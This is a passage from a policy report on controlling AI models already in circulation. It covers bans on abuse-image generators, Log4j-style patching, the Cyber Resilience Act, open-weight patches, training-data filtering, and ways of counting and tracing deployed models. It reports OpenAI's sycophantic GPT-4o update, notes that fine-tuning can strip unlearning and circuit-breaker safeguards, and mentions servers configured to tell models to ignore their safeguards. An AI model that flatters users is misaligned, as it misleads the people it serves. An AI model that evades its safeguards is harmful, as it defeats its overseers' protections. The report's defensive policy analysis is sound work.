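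Pressure from payment companies was effective because the sites needed income. But a payment company does not have to define an offence or hear objections, and a site that fears losing its income may also remove lawful material. Civitai's ban covered every model of a real person, whether or not anyone had used it for sexual images.

Users soon uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. It is a minimum, since people could also have shared copies privately or on other sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some prohibited models remained accessible on the original sites after the removals.

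These figures show how many files survived, but give little indication of whether people used them less. The removals may still have deterred casual users. A fair test would compare downloads across all the main sites before and after May 2025. The title of *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) suggests that such measures had little lasting effect, but the paper is about the pornography, not the number of models.

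Civitai has been stricter with models for producing child abuse images. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them and removing five to ten a month, though these numbers include only what it caught. Hawkins and colleagues take this as evidence that a site can enforce its rules when it looks for violations.

### The UK offence of possessing a model

UK law already banned images of child sexual abuse, including those made with AI, but not models adapted to produce them. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an anonymous web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, with links to models that imitated 128 victims. Until the new law takes effect, police who find such a model but no images may have nothing to charge its owner with.

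Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. The law covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can apply to a complete model, an add-on file or a website that runs a model for its users. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Company managers are personally liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it. The offence also applies to British nationals abroad.

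A person has a defence if they prove that someone sent them the model unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Further defences protect the intelligence services, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people preventing or investigating crime. The operator of a website that stores users' files is not guilty if it did not know about the model when the user uploaded it and it removes the model promptly on finding out.

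This last rule makes it safe for a site to act on reports but gives it little reason to search its files, because a site that never checks them may never gain the knowledge that would make it liable.

The act has no exemption for files obtained earlier. A man who downloaded an illegal model in 2024 would not be guilty under section 72 of possessing it before the section takes effect, but he would commit the offence by keeping it afterwards. If he had made the model himself, the law would punish only his continued possession, not the earlier making. The position of someone who has forgotten an old backup is less certain, because none of the listed defences clearly covers forgetting.

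Unlike the Australian and New Zealand gun bans, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* offers no payment for surrender. Payment is hardly necessary, since a holder can delete a file in seconds at no cost. Holders also have a very weak claim that they relied on the old law, because the images these models exist to produce were already illegal. Under section 255, the government could still add transitional rules when it brings the offence into force.

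The act became law on 29 April 2026, and some other parts took effect two months later, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the image-generator offences as not in force. Scotland and Northern Ireland have almost identical offences, but their own authorities choose the starting dates, so a file could become illegal in London before it does in Edinburgh.

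### How the EU prohibition differs

The EU's ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, restricts companies that release or use AI systems. It does not create a general offence of possession:

| | UK offence | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | What someone made or adapted the model for | The system's purpose, or inadequate safeguards where such output is foreseeable |
| Copy on a private computer | Illegal to keep | Not covered if the person's use is purely personal |
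| Type of penalty | Prison or a fine | Fines |
| Realistic intimate images of adults | Not covered by this offence | Covered if the person has not consented |

The EU ban covers more developers than the UK offence, because a developer would not commit the UK offence through poor safeguards alone. For intimate images of adults, the UK has a separate offence on "nudification tools". According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* overview, this offence covers making and supplying the tools but not possessing them.

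The EU rule applies to AI systems, and it is doubtful whether a small add-on file counts as a system before somebody combines it with a generator. The UK wording avoids that problem by covering any "thing". National criminal law still applies to people in the EU who make abuse images at home. The EU ban on systems that produce child abuse images also allows a defence in national law for people with a legal right to handle such material, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls a "without right" defence.

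*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, accepts that the ban is meant to address real harms, but objects that legislators rushed it through when the AI Act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are banned in the EU. A customer abroad could then put the model online, where people in Europe could download it.

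### Finding illegal models

A possession offence gives every holder a reason to delete a model, but it does not help police identify them. Officers will probably find most illegal models while searching a suspect's devices for images, as with printable gun files. The offence is still useful in those cases, because a suspect may have deleted the images and kept the model.

The Crime and Policing Act also lets border officers require people whom they reasonably suspect of carrying abuse images to unlock their phones and computers. A scan of about 15 seconds then checks the devices for images already in a police database. The UK government acknowledges that the scan cannot find new images. By the same reasoning, the scan would miss a model unless the database held a fingerprint of that file, and changing a file even slightly changes its exact fingerprint.

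### Authorised testing

Developers who tested whether a model could produce abuse images risked creating illegal images themselves. In November 2025 the government told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government proposed letting ministers authorise particular people to carry out tests under strict conditions.

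The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for investigating illegal image generators. According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, the power that replaces it lets ministers create defences for authorised testers, because developers could not otherwise tell when their safeguards had failed. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says the tests can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

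BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to test models before release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. This would permit testing without requiring it. Testing is also much less useful for models that are already public. The owner of a hosted model can correct a fault that a tester finds, but for an open-weight model the result mainly helps download sites decide what to remove.

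### The risk to general-purpose models

Offenders often start from ordinary image generators, so a developer might worry that its own product "facilitates" the crime. The UK offence gives developers good protection, because it depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for, not on what the model can do. The UK government has also said in a factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". This is a little too broad, because a court would apply the Act rather than the factsheet, and a developer who deliberately optimised a model for abuse images would clearly be guilty.

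Models adapted for legal pornography are harder to classify. Prosecutors would have to prove a model's purpose from evidence such as its description, its training data or its maker's messages. Hawkins and colleagues think some creators already disguise their models' purpose to satisfy the rules of download sites, and a criminal penalty gives them a stronger reason to do so. Academic researchers have no specific exemption. A researcher who downloads thousands of models to study them could rely on the defence of ignorance only until something about a file gave cause for suspicion.

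Other critics want rules that cover more models. The specialists writing in IEEE Spectrum proposed that platforms remove any generator known to have been trained on abuse images or capable of producing them. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* also calls on developers and hosting sites to take models down. The IEEE Spectrum proposal would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 because of its training data, but the UK offence probably does not apply to the model, because its developers built it as a general image generator.

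A test based on capability could remove many open-weight image generators, including those from careful developers, because users can retrain them after download. A test based on training data is more precise but easiest to apply to developers who publish their data. Developers who keep their data secret might escape it, which would discourage the openness that let Thiel find the problem. The EU's test of adequate safeguards avoids some of these problems because it excludes what a system can do only after significant modification. It gives developers a reason to filter their data and test their models before release, but it cannot improve the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people already have.

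## Patching software and models after release

A patch lets holders keep a product while fixing its fault, which makes it more attractive than a ban or a buyback. But it works only if someone finds the fault and makes a fix, holders hear about the fix and install it, and the supplier stops distributing the old version.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 organisations run a faulty program. If 80% of them hear about the fix and 75% of those install it, 6,000 copies are repaired and 4,000 remain faulty. If the download site still offers the old version and another 500 organisations install it over the next year, the total rises to 4,500 faulty copies.

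### Log4j, a fault inside thousands of programs

Log4j is free software that other programs use to record what happens on a computer. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of software packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a new feature that accidentally let attackers run their own code on a computer by getting Log4j to log certain text. Nobody reported the fault to Apache for eight years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, describes what happened next in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

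An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Apache about the fault on 24 November 2021. Apache's developers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do. On 9 December, before they released it, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board thought the company might have worked out the fault from a test version of the fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the corrected version the next day, 16 days after the engineer's report. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

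Installing the fix took much longer than making it. Apache had no list of users, and many organisations did not know they used Log4j because it was built into products they had bought. They often had to wait for the suppliers of those products to issue updates. Researchers kept finding faults, so Apache released three further versions by 28 December, and organisations that had quickly installed the first fix had to upgrade again. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person.

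Legal pressure probably helped. On 17 December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the fault. The Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it would pursue those that failed to protect consumers' data, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that the warning prompted many companies to act. A government can therefore speed up patching by penalising organisations that neglect it, if they are visible and have something to lose.

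The Board found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, and no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But many organisations did not record attacks that used Log4j, and most reporting was voluntary. The Board called the fault an "endemic vulnerability" and expected faulty copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

### Who still downloads the faulty versions

The best-known figures since then come from Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components and so benefits from concern about them. In January 2022, nearly half of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, which used Sonatype's data. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* puts the share at about 13% in 2025, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. If the share fell at a constant rate, it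 halved in a little under two years each time, but two figures are too few to tell whether the rate was constant.

The share also varied by country, at 29% in India, 28% in China and 9% in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*. Sonatype blames developers who choose a component once and never look at it again, and components hidden inside other components.

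Downloads are as poor a measure of the installed base here as they were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A server untouched since 2020, for example, does not appear in the figures. But the figures do show that the last step of the patch, removing the faulty versions, never happened. Four years after the fix, developers could still get them from Maven Central, the main download site for such components. Deleting them would prevent new faulty installations, but it would also break programs that fetch those exact versions automatically, including some whose owners have made the fault harmless in another way.

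### Old products under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected devices and software sold in the EU, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and list at least the top-level components of each product. Where automatic updates are suitable, manufacturers must switch them on by default and let users opt out easily. The component list would help with a flaw like the one in Log4j only if the manufacturer listed more than the minimum, because Log4j was often several layers down, inside other components.

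A product sold before that date is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, much like a high-risk system under Article 111 of the AI Act. A substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. This definition could have discouraged manufacturers from patching old products, as New Source Review discouraged improvements to old power plants.

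In July 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance that addresses substantial modification. The guidance is not legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but national authorities will probably follow it, since Jones Day (2026) expects them to consult it to interpret the Cyber Resilience Act consistently. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said the final text reduced the risk that routine security fixes would trigger disproportionate burdens (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, 2026).

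The one exception to this exemption is reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, however old the product is. *Products You Placed on the Market Years Ago Are Covered* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, sets out the deadlines. For example, if a company sold a router in 2019 and learns at noon on 1 March 2027 that attackers are exploiting a fault in it, the company must send an early warning by noon on 2 March and a fuller notification by noon on 4 March. If it has a fix ready on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April. It must also tell affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the national response teams that receive the reports may tell them instead.

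The manufacturer does not have to make the fix. cyberresilienceact.eu cites the Commission's view that a company may be unable even to investigate an old product, because the people who understood the code have left or nobody can rebuild the program. Requiring a repair would then be pointless, but a warning still lets users disconnect or replace the router. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards, such as foundations that support free software, from all fines.

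A similar duty would suit AI models because the developer can comply without controlling the copies, as with California's training-data summaries. However, the European Union does not treat releasing free and open-source software as commercial if its maker earns nothing from it, so a laboratory that gives its weights away might have no duties as a manufacturer under this act.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

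The owner of a hosted model can make and install a fix without help from users. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of a model update and its reversal. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

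OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. It had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery in its release process and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release.

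OpenAI controlled every copy of its model, so it could repair the fault in a day, but that control had also let it spread the fault to every user in two days. OpenAI could also return to a sound version, whereas the Log4j fault was eight years old, so users could not remove it by undoing a recent update. A rule that relies on hosts to reverse bad updates should therefore require them to keep the previous version ready to run.

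### What a patch for open weights can be

The developer of an open-weight model can make a fix just as easily, but each holder decides whether to use it. There are four main kinds:

| Patch | What the holder gets | What the holder can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| New version | A complete replacement for the weights | Keep running the old file |
| Add-on | A small file of adjustments to the existing weights | Run the model without it |
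| External filter | A separate program that checks requests and answers | Disconnect it |
| Targeted unlearning | Weights, or an add-on, trained to suppress particular knowledge | Decline it, or train the model further until the knowledge returns |

An external filter is the easiest safeguard to update, because the developer can change it without changing the model. It is also the easiest to remove, but only for whoever runs the model. If a bank installs a filter on its own server, its employees cannot switch it off. A filter can therefore work well when a company offers an open-weight model to customers, but hardly at all when someone who wants to avoid the filter runs the model on their own computer.

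Unlearning may not permanently remove knowledge from a model. Researchers have found that further training usually changes a model only superficially, without erasing what it already knows. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), existing methods of suppressing knowledge can be deliberately undone, can have serious side effects and are difficult to evaluate.

A holder can also undo a patch by accident. Many organisations train an open-weight model further on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. This safeguard uses small add-ons to scramble the model's processing of a dangerous subject. Özcan and colleagues cite a study with a similar finding and add that standard tests often fail to reveal the damage. A company that customises a patched model therefore needs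 to test the safeguards again, and probably to reapply them.

Derivatives make this harder still, because a developer's new version does not fix models that others made from the old one. Whoever made the derivative would have to repeat the repair, and an add-on designed for the original weights may not work properly on altered ones. Log4j users also depended on suppliers for updates, but most of those suppliers were companies with customers to support, while the maker of a popular derivative may be one person who has lost interest in it.

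### How soon holders change versions

There is only indirect evidence on how quickly people stop using old open-weight models. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This shows that people take up new models quickly, but not that they stop running the old ones. People kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its developer had withdrawn it, which suggests that old models can stay in use.

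Holders usually change models to get better performance, so they have much less reason to install a patch that only makes a model safer. The patch may even make the model slightly worse for them, for instance if a filter blocks harmless requests. A developer can encourage adoption by including the safety fix in a new version that people want anyway. The Cyber Resilience Act takes the opposite approach for software and requires separate security updates where technically feasible, so that users can get a fix without accepting other changes. Separate fixes suit a company with a carefully tested system, which may refuse any update that could change how the model answers.

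Automatic updates, like those for the small model in Google's Chrome browser, remove much of the delay in patching. They work there because Google controls the program that runs the model, whereas a publisher that releases only the weights has no such control. A rule could require companies that sell programs containing a model to provide automatic updates, even when the model runs entirely on the customer's machine.

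### Careless holders and hostile ones

The organisations that ran Log4j were themselves at risk from its flaw, so they had a good reason to install the fix once they knew about it. An AI model can also have flaws that put its holders at risk, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Given a warning and an easy update, most holders should eventually fix such flaws, and those that don't will mostly be careless or short of staff.

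However, if the fault is that a model helps people build weapons, a holder who wants to build one may see it as an advantage. That person will decline the patch, and may learn from the announcement what the unpatched model can do. Attackers already study software fixes to find the faults they correct. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions a 2022 case in which attackers did this within 48 hours for a set of VMware updates. A developer that announces a dangerous ability in an open-weight model has to weigh the benefit of warning careful holders against the risk of informing hostile ones.

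The value of patching open weights depends heavily on whether a regulator is more worried about accidents or deliberate misuse. Suppose that holders of a model cause 100 accidental incidents a year and 10 deliberate ones, and that each deliberate incident does 100 times as much harm as an accidental one. A patch that prevents 80% of the accidents and none of the deliberate misuse cuts the number of incidents by 73%, from 110 to 30. If each accident counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls by only about 7%, from 1,100 to 1,020. If deliberate incidents were no worse than accidents, harm would also fall by 73%.

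### Safeguards that developers build in before release

Someone who has a copy of a model and wants to misuse it will not install a safeguard and can often remove one, so some researchers have tried to make models that never learn the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by removing biology texts related to weapons from the training data.

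The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, and passed about 92% of documents without further checks. A small language model then checked whether the rest were actually about the dangerous subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught. These made up between 8% and 9% of the data and included much harmless science.

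The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and one on the full data. They then tested the models on biology that an expert on biological weapons would know but that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options.

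On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant biology texts. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text did not weaken the protection, so a careless holder who customises a filtered model is much less likely to undo its safeguard.

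Lee and colleagues (2025) had reached similar conclusions with much smaller models, as O'Brien and colleagues note. The results are promising, but they have several limits:

- The models were small and had no training as chatbots. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and filtering may work differently at that size.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood a combination of methods.
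- The researchers accept that 300 million tokens is not very much. They think a shortage of good data might stop an attacker before a shortage of computing power does, but they did not test this.
- The tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning a laboratory technique but would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery. The team also tried teaching models false biology to make the gap in their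 knowledge harder to fill, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the test.

The main difficulty for rule-makers is that filtering happens before training, so nobody can apply it to an existing model. A developer would have to train a new model on filtered data, and anyone with a copy of the old one would still have access to the information that filtering was meant to exclude. A filtering requirement would therefore do little against hostile users as long as they could download an older, unfiltered model that was just as capable. It would start to matter once new models were clearly more useful for causing harm than the best unfiltered ones, which is a reason to introduce it before then.

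## Finding and counting models that people run themselves

Neither a developer that patches an open-weight model nor a government that bans one has a list of the people running it. Researchers have nothing like the air measurements that revealed illegal CFC-11 production, so they have scanned the internet for exposed servers, counted downloads and traced how one model descends from another.

### Scanning the internet for Ollama servers

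Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on a person's own computer. By default, only programs on that computer can reach it. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet who finds it may be able to use it without a password.

In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers*, which described a search for such servers that it conducted with Censys, a company that maps the internet. In outline, a scanner tries to connect to internet addresses, recognises Ollama from the reply, and requests a list of the server's models and their capabilities. Over 293 days, the scanners made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

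Far fewer servers were running at any one time than the researchers found in total. They saw 36% of the total only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. In a separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts.

A long scan can produce a large total even if the number of servers running never changes. Suppose 10,000 servers are reachable on any day, and each day 500 of them disappear and are replaced by new ones. After 293 days a scanner will have counted 156,000 servers, though S(t) in the stock-and-flow model is still 10,000.

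The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, servers or days. Most of the models were fairly small, and 72% of the recorded formats, compressed or uncompressed, used only four bits per parameter. In a four-bit format, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB and can run on a good laptop. The scan therefore provides little evidence about models as large as Kimi K3.

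Llama led on Ollama servers even though customers of hosted services had largely abandoned it. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Meta's share of open-model use on the marketplace OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Their figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, and the "Llama" label on Ollama servers may include other companies' models with the same design. Still, the contrast suggests that old models stay on private machines well after customers of hosted services have stopped using them.

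Over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to run code or fetch data. An intruder could do more harm through such a server than through one that only writes text, although a model may support tools without its owner having connected any. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could see only some servers' instructions, so the true number is probably higher.

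Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the servers, and home and telecom networks hosted another 32%. The researchers could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but SentinelLABS points out that there may be no one with the same power over a computer in someone's home.

An internet scan misses every Ollama server that still has the default setting, every server behind a firewall, and every machine that is offline or runs other software. The size of this hidden group is unknown. If one Ollama server in 50 is exposed, 23,000 exposed servers would mean 1.15 million in total, but if one in 500 is exposed, the total would be 11.5 million. Owners who expose their servers may also choose different models from those who do not. A scan can miss exposed servers too, because Censys found over 25% of them on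 ports (the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections) other than Ollama's usual one.

### Why a download is neither a user nor a running copy

Download counts cover many more models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model pages on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The site publishes a download count for each, but according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this is a count of requests for certain files, often a small one describing the model's design. It includes requests that only check the file without downloading it.

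In an invented example, three kinds of users download a model during a 30-day month:

| Who downloads it | Downloads | Downloads, at most one per user per day | Copies running at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who each try it once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| A company whose automatic tests fetch it 200 times a day | 6,000 | 30 | 0 |
| A bank that copies the file to 300 servers | 1 | 1 | 300 |
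| Total | 7,001 | 1,031 | 500 |

If the company doubles its tests, the raw count rises to 13,001 but the number of running copies stays the same. Counting each user once a day removes most of this inflation. It doesn't correct for the bank, which has 60% of the running copies but appears as one download. Lambert and Brand describe both problems. They add that cloud companies may keep their own copies of popular models and that people also download from other sites.

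Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, made the daily correction in *Economies of Open Intelligence* using the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of downloads. They give the total as 2.2 billion downloads in one place and 1.7 billion in another. They describe downloads as "at best proxies for real usage".

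Even after this correction, old models had suspiciously many downloads. For example, automatic tests of vLLM, a program for running models, download a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore based much of their analysis on downloads made within a year of a model's release. This filter makes sense for studying popularity, but a regulator interested in the installed base needs to know about the older models it removes.

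The filter also depends on the upload date. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, the site recorded re-uploaded copies as new. Two pages with the model's name together account for 3.5% of downloads of models created in the following year.

### Families of derivative models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct derivatives, five made by further training and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18 have derivatives of their own. Some other families extend to nearly 40 generations.

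Information about a model gets lost as people modify and share it. A derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated. The licence changes in 15% of parent-child pairs, usually to a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms, but the most common replacement for it has no such condition. A regulator therefore can't assume that a warning or restriction attached to the original will reach people who use its derivatives.

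These trees include only relationships that uploaders declared. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that about 60% of more than 800,000 models had no useful documentation of their origins. Documentation for the rest often named the first ancestor instead of the direct parent. Uploaders can also hide a model's origin by leaving the field blank.

### Identifying undeclared derivatives

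According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a model's vulnerabilities pass to models trained from it. A developer that finds a serious fault in its model would want to find those models and warn their makers too.

If an investigator has a model's weights, the most direct method is to compare them with those of possible parent models. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from scratch have very different weights. The tool described in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical 15 GB model and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for 13 out of 13 models, with no false matches in 107 comparisons.

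The tool can also work out the recipe for some merged models. If one parent has the value 0.20 at some position, the other has 0.60 and the merged model has 0.30, the first parent's share a satisfies

0.20a + 0.60(1 − a) = 0.30

so a is 75%. The tool fits the shares over about half a million positions. For a merged model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it calculated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It needs a list of possible parents, however, and gives misleading shares if the real one is missing.

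*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) correctly separated three relatives of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models of the same design. The method removes a pattern that all trained models of this kind share, then compares what remains. Two relatives scored above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the third, which had been trained much further, scored 0.336. The unrelated models scored almost exactly zero. The method cannot determine which of two relatives came first, and it only compares models with the same dimensions. It still worked after some attempts at disguise, but Thakur and Khoury do not claim that it would work after all of them.

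These are small tests, and a tool with a true error rate of nearly 3% could still make no errors in 107 comparisons. Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, which passes on none of the original weights. A US agency could use such a tool to find DeepSeek's weights in a supplier's product, but not to recognise a model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

Where a company offers a model only over the internet, an investigator can test its answers to questions instead. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer, and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. Across 770 pairs of models, this method detected 87.8% of related models with a false-alarm rate of 1%, assuming that nobody had adapted the suspect model to evade the test. An earlier method, in *Model Provenance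 Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), found over 80% of related models, and more than 90% of the matches it reported were correct.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough for checking a single suspected model but too high for searching a whole download site. If 1,000 of a million models descended from a banned one, a test with Stemma's accuracy would find 878 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others. Only about one flagged model in twelve would be a real descendant. An agency could use the questions to narrow the search and then compare weights, but it should not order removals based on the answers alone.

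A developer can also put a mark in a model before release. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) slightly changed a model's final layer so that the model uses certain words more often in certain contexts. A reader would not notice the pattern, but the developer can detect it. The method detected at least 99% of marked text at a 1% false alarm rate. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) found that further training the model or merging it with others weakens such marks, and proposed a more durable version.

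OpenStamp cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, since anyone can keep using the unmarked file. A duty to mark models, like filtering training data, would help only with later releases. A mark in a piece of text identifies the model that wrote it, but not the machine the model ran on.

### What clouds, download sites and companies could record

Companies that run open-weight models for customers already know which model handles each request, because they charge for it. They could report monthly totals for each model without revealing prompts or customers' names. OpenRouter has already shared such totals for its most used open models. Reporting would cost little. The main objection is that the figures could help competitors, but a regulator could publish only totals combined across companies.

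A company that only rents out machines usually does not know what its customers run. To find out, it might have to inspect their disks, which may hold medical records or trade secrets, and customers would have good reason to object. A more limited rule could require anyone renting, say, 16 or more data-centre chips to declare the models they run. Some customers would lie, but a false declaration would give investigators something specific to check. This rule would cover most rented copies of Kimi K3 but almost none of the small models found in the Ollama scan.

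Download sites could record which account took which version of a file. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called Hugging Face a possible chokepoint for AI policy, but the company has chosen to record fairly little about individual downloads. In the forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*, a developer asked who was using a model and was told that, for privacy reasons, the site does not log which user downloads which model. Hugging Face shows organisations how much data each member has downloaded, but not which files. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, publishers on an expensive plan can export anonymised records of individual requests.

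Some publishers already require users of their models to accept conditions and share information about themselves. In 2025, such models accounted for 1.2% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail.

A list of downloaders could expose what journalists, researchers or political opponents are working on, and a hacker could steal it. But a site could keep the list for a limited period and send warnings itself, without giving names to the developer or the government. The law could require officials to get a court order to see the list. These limits would protect most users if the site and the courts followed them. Strict identity checks would drive some people to other sites or to file sharing, where nobody keeps a list. The records also would not identify anyone who downloaded a model before logging began.

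Companies and public agencies could keep an inventory of the models they run, with each model's version, supplier and location, and a digital fingerprint of its file. This is a burden for a small firm, so a rule might apply only to large organisations and sensitive uses, where the work is probably worthwhile. Recording 200 models at two hours each would take an agency 400 hours, while one US department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability. But an attacker could use an inventory to work out which faults to try, which is a good reason to leave it with the organisation and let regulators inspect it when necessary.

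A similar duty would not work for private individuals. The government would have to search home computers or rely on people to report themselves. Either would be a serious intrusion, and most of the models it found would be harmless.

### Which copies each source reveals

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internet scan | Running copies that outsiders can reach | Offline machines, protected servers and stored files |
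| Hosts' usage records | Use by paying customers | Copies that people run themselves |
| Download counts | Demand for a file on one site | Later copying, and whether anyone runs the file |
| Declared family trees | Published derivatives with a named parent | Private and undeclared derivatives |
| Comparison of weights | The ancestry of a model already found | Models nobody has found, and distilled ones |
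| Company inventories | Known copies inside an organisation | Unrecorded copies and private individuals |

A regulator could combine two of these sources to estimate how many copies both have missed. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 organisations running a model, company inventories list 500, and 100 organisations appear in both. The scan found a fifth of those in the inventories. If it also found a fifth of all the others, the total is about 5,000. In general, if the two lists contain n1 and n2 organisations and share m, the estimate is

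N = n1 × n2/m

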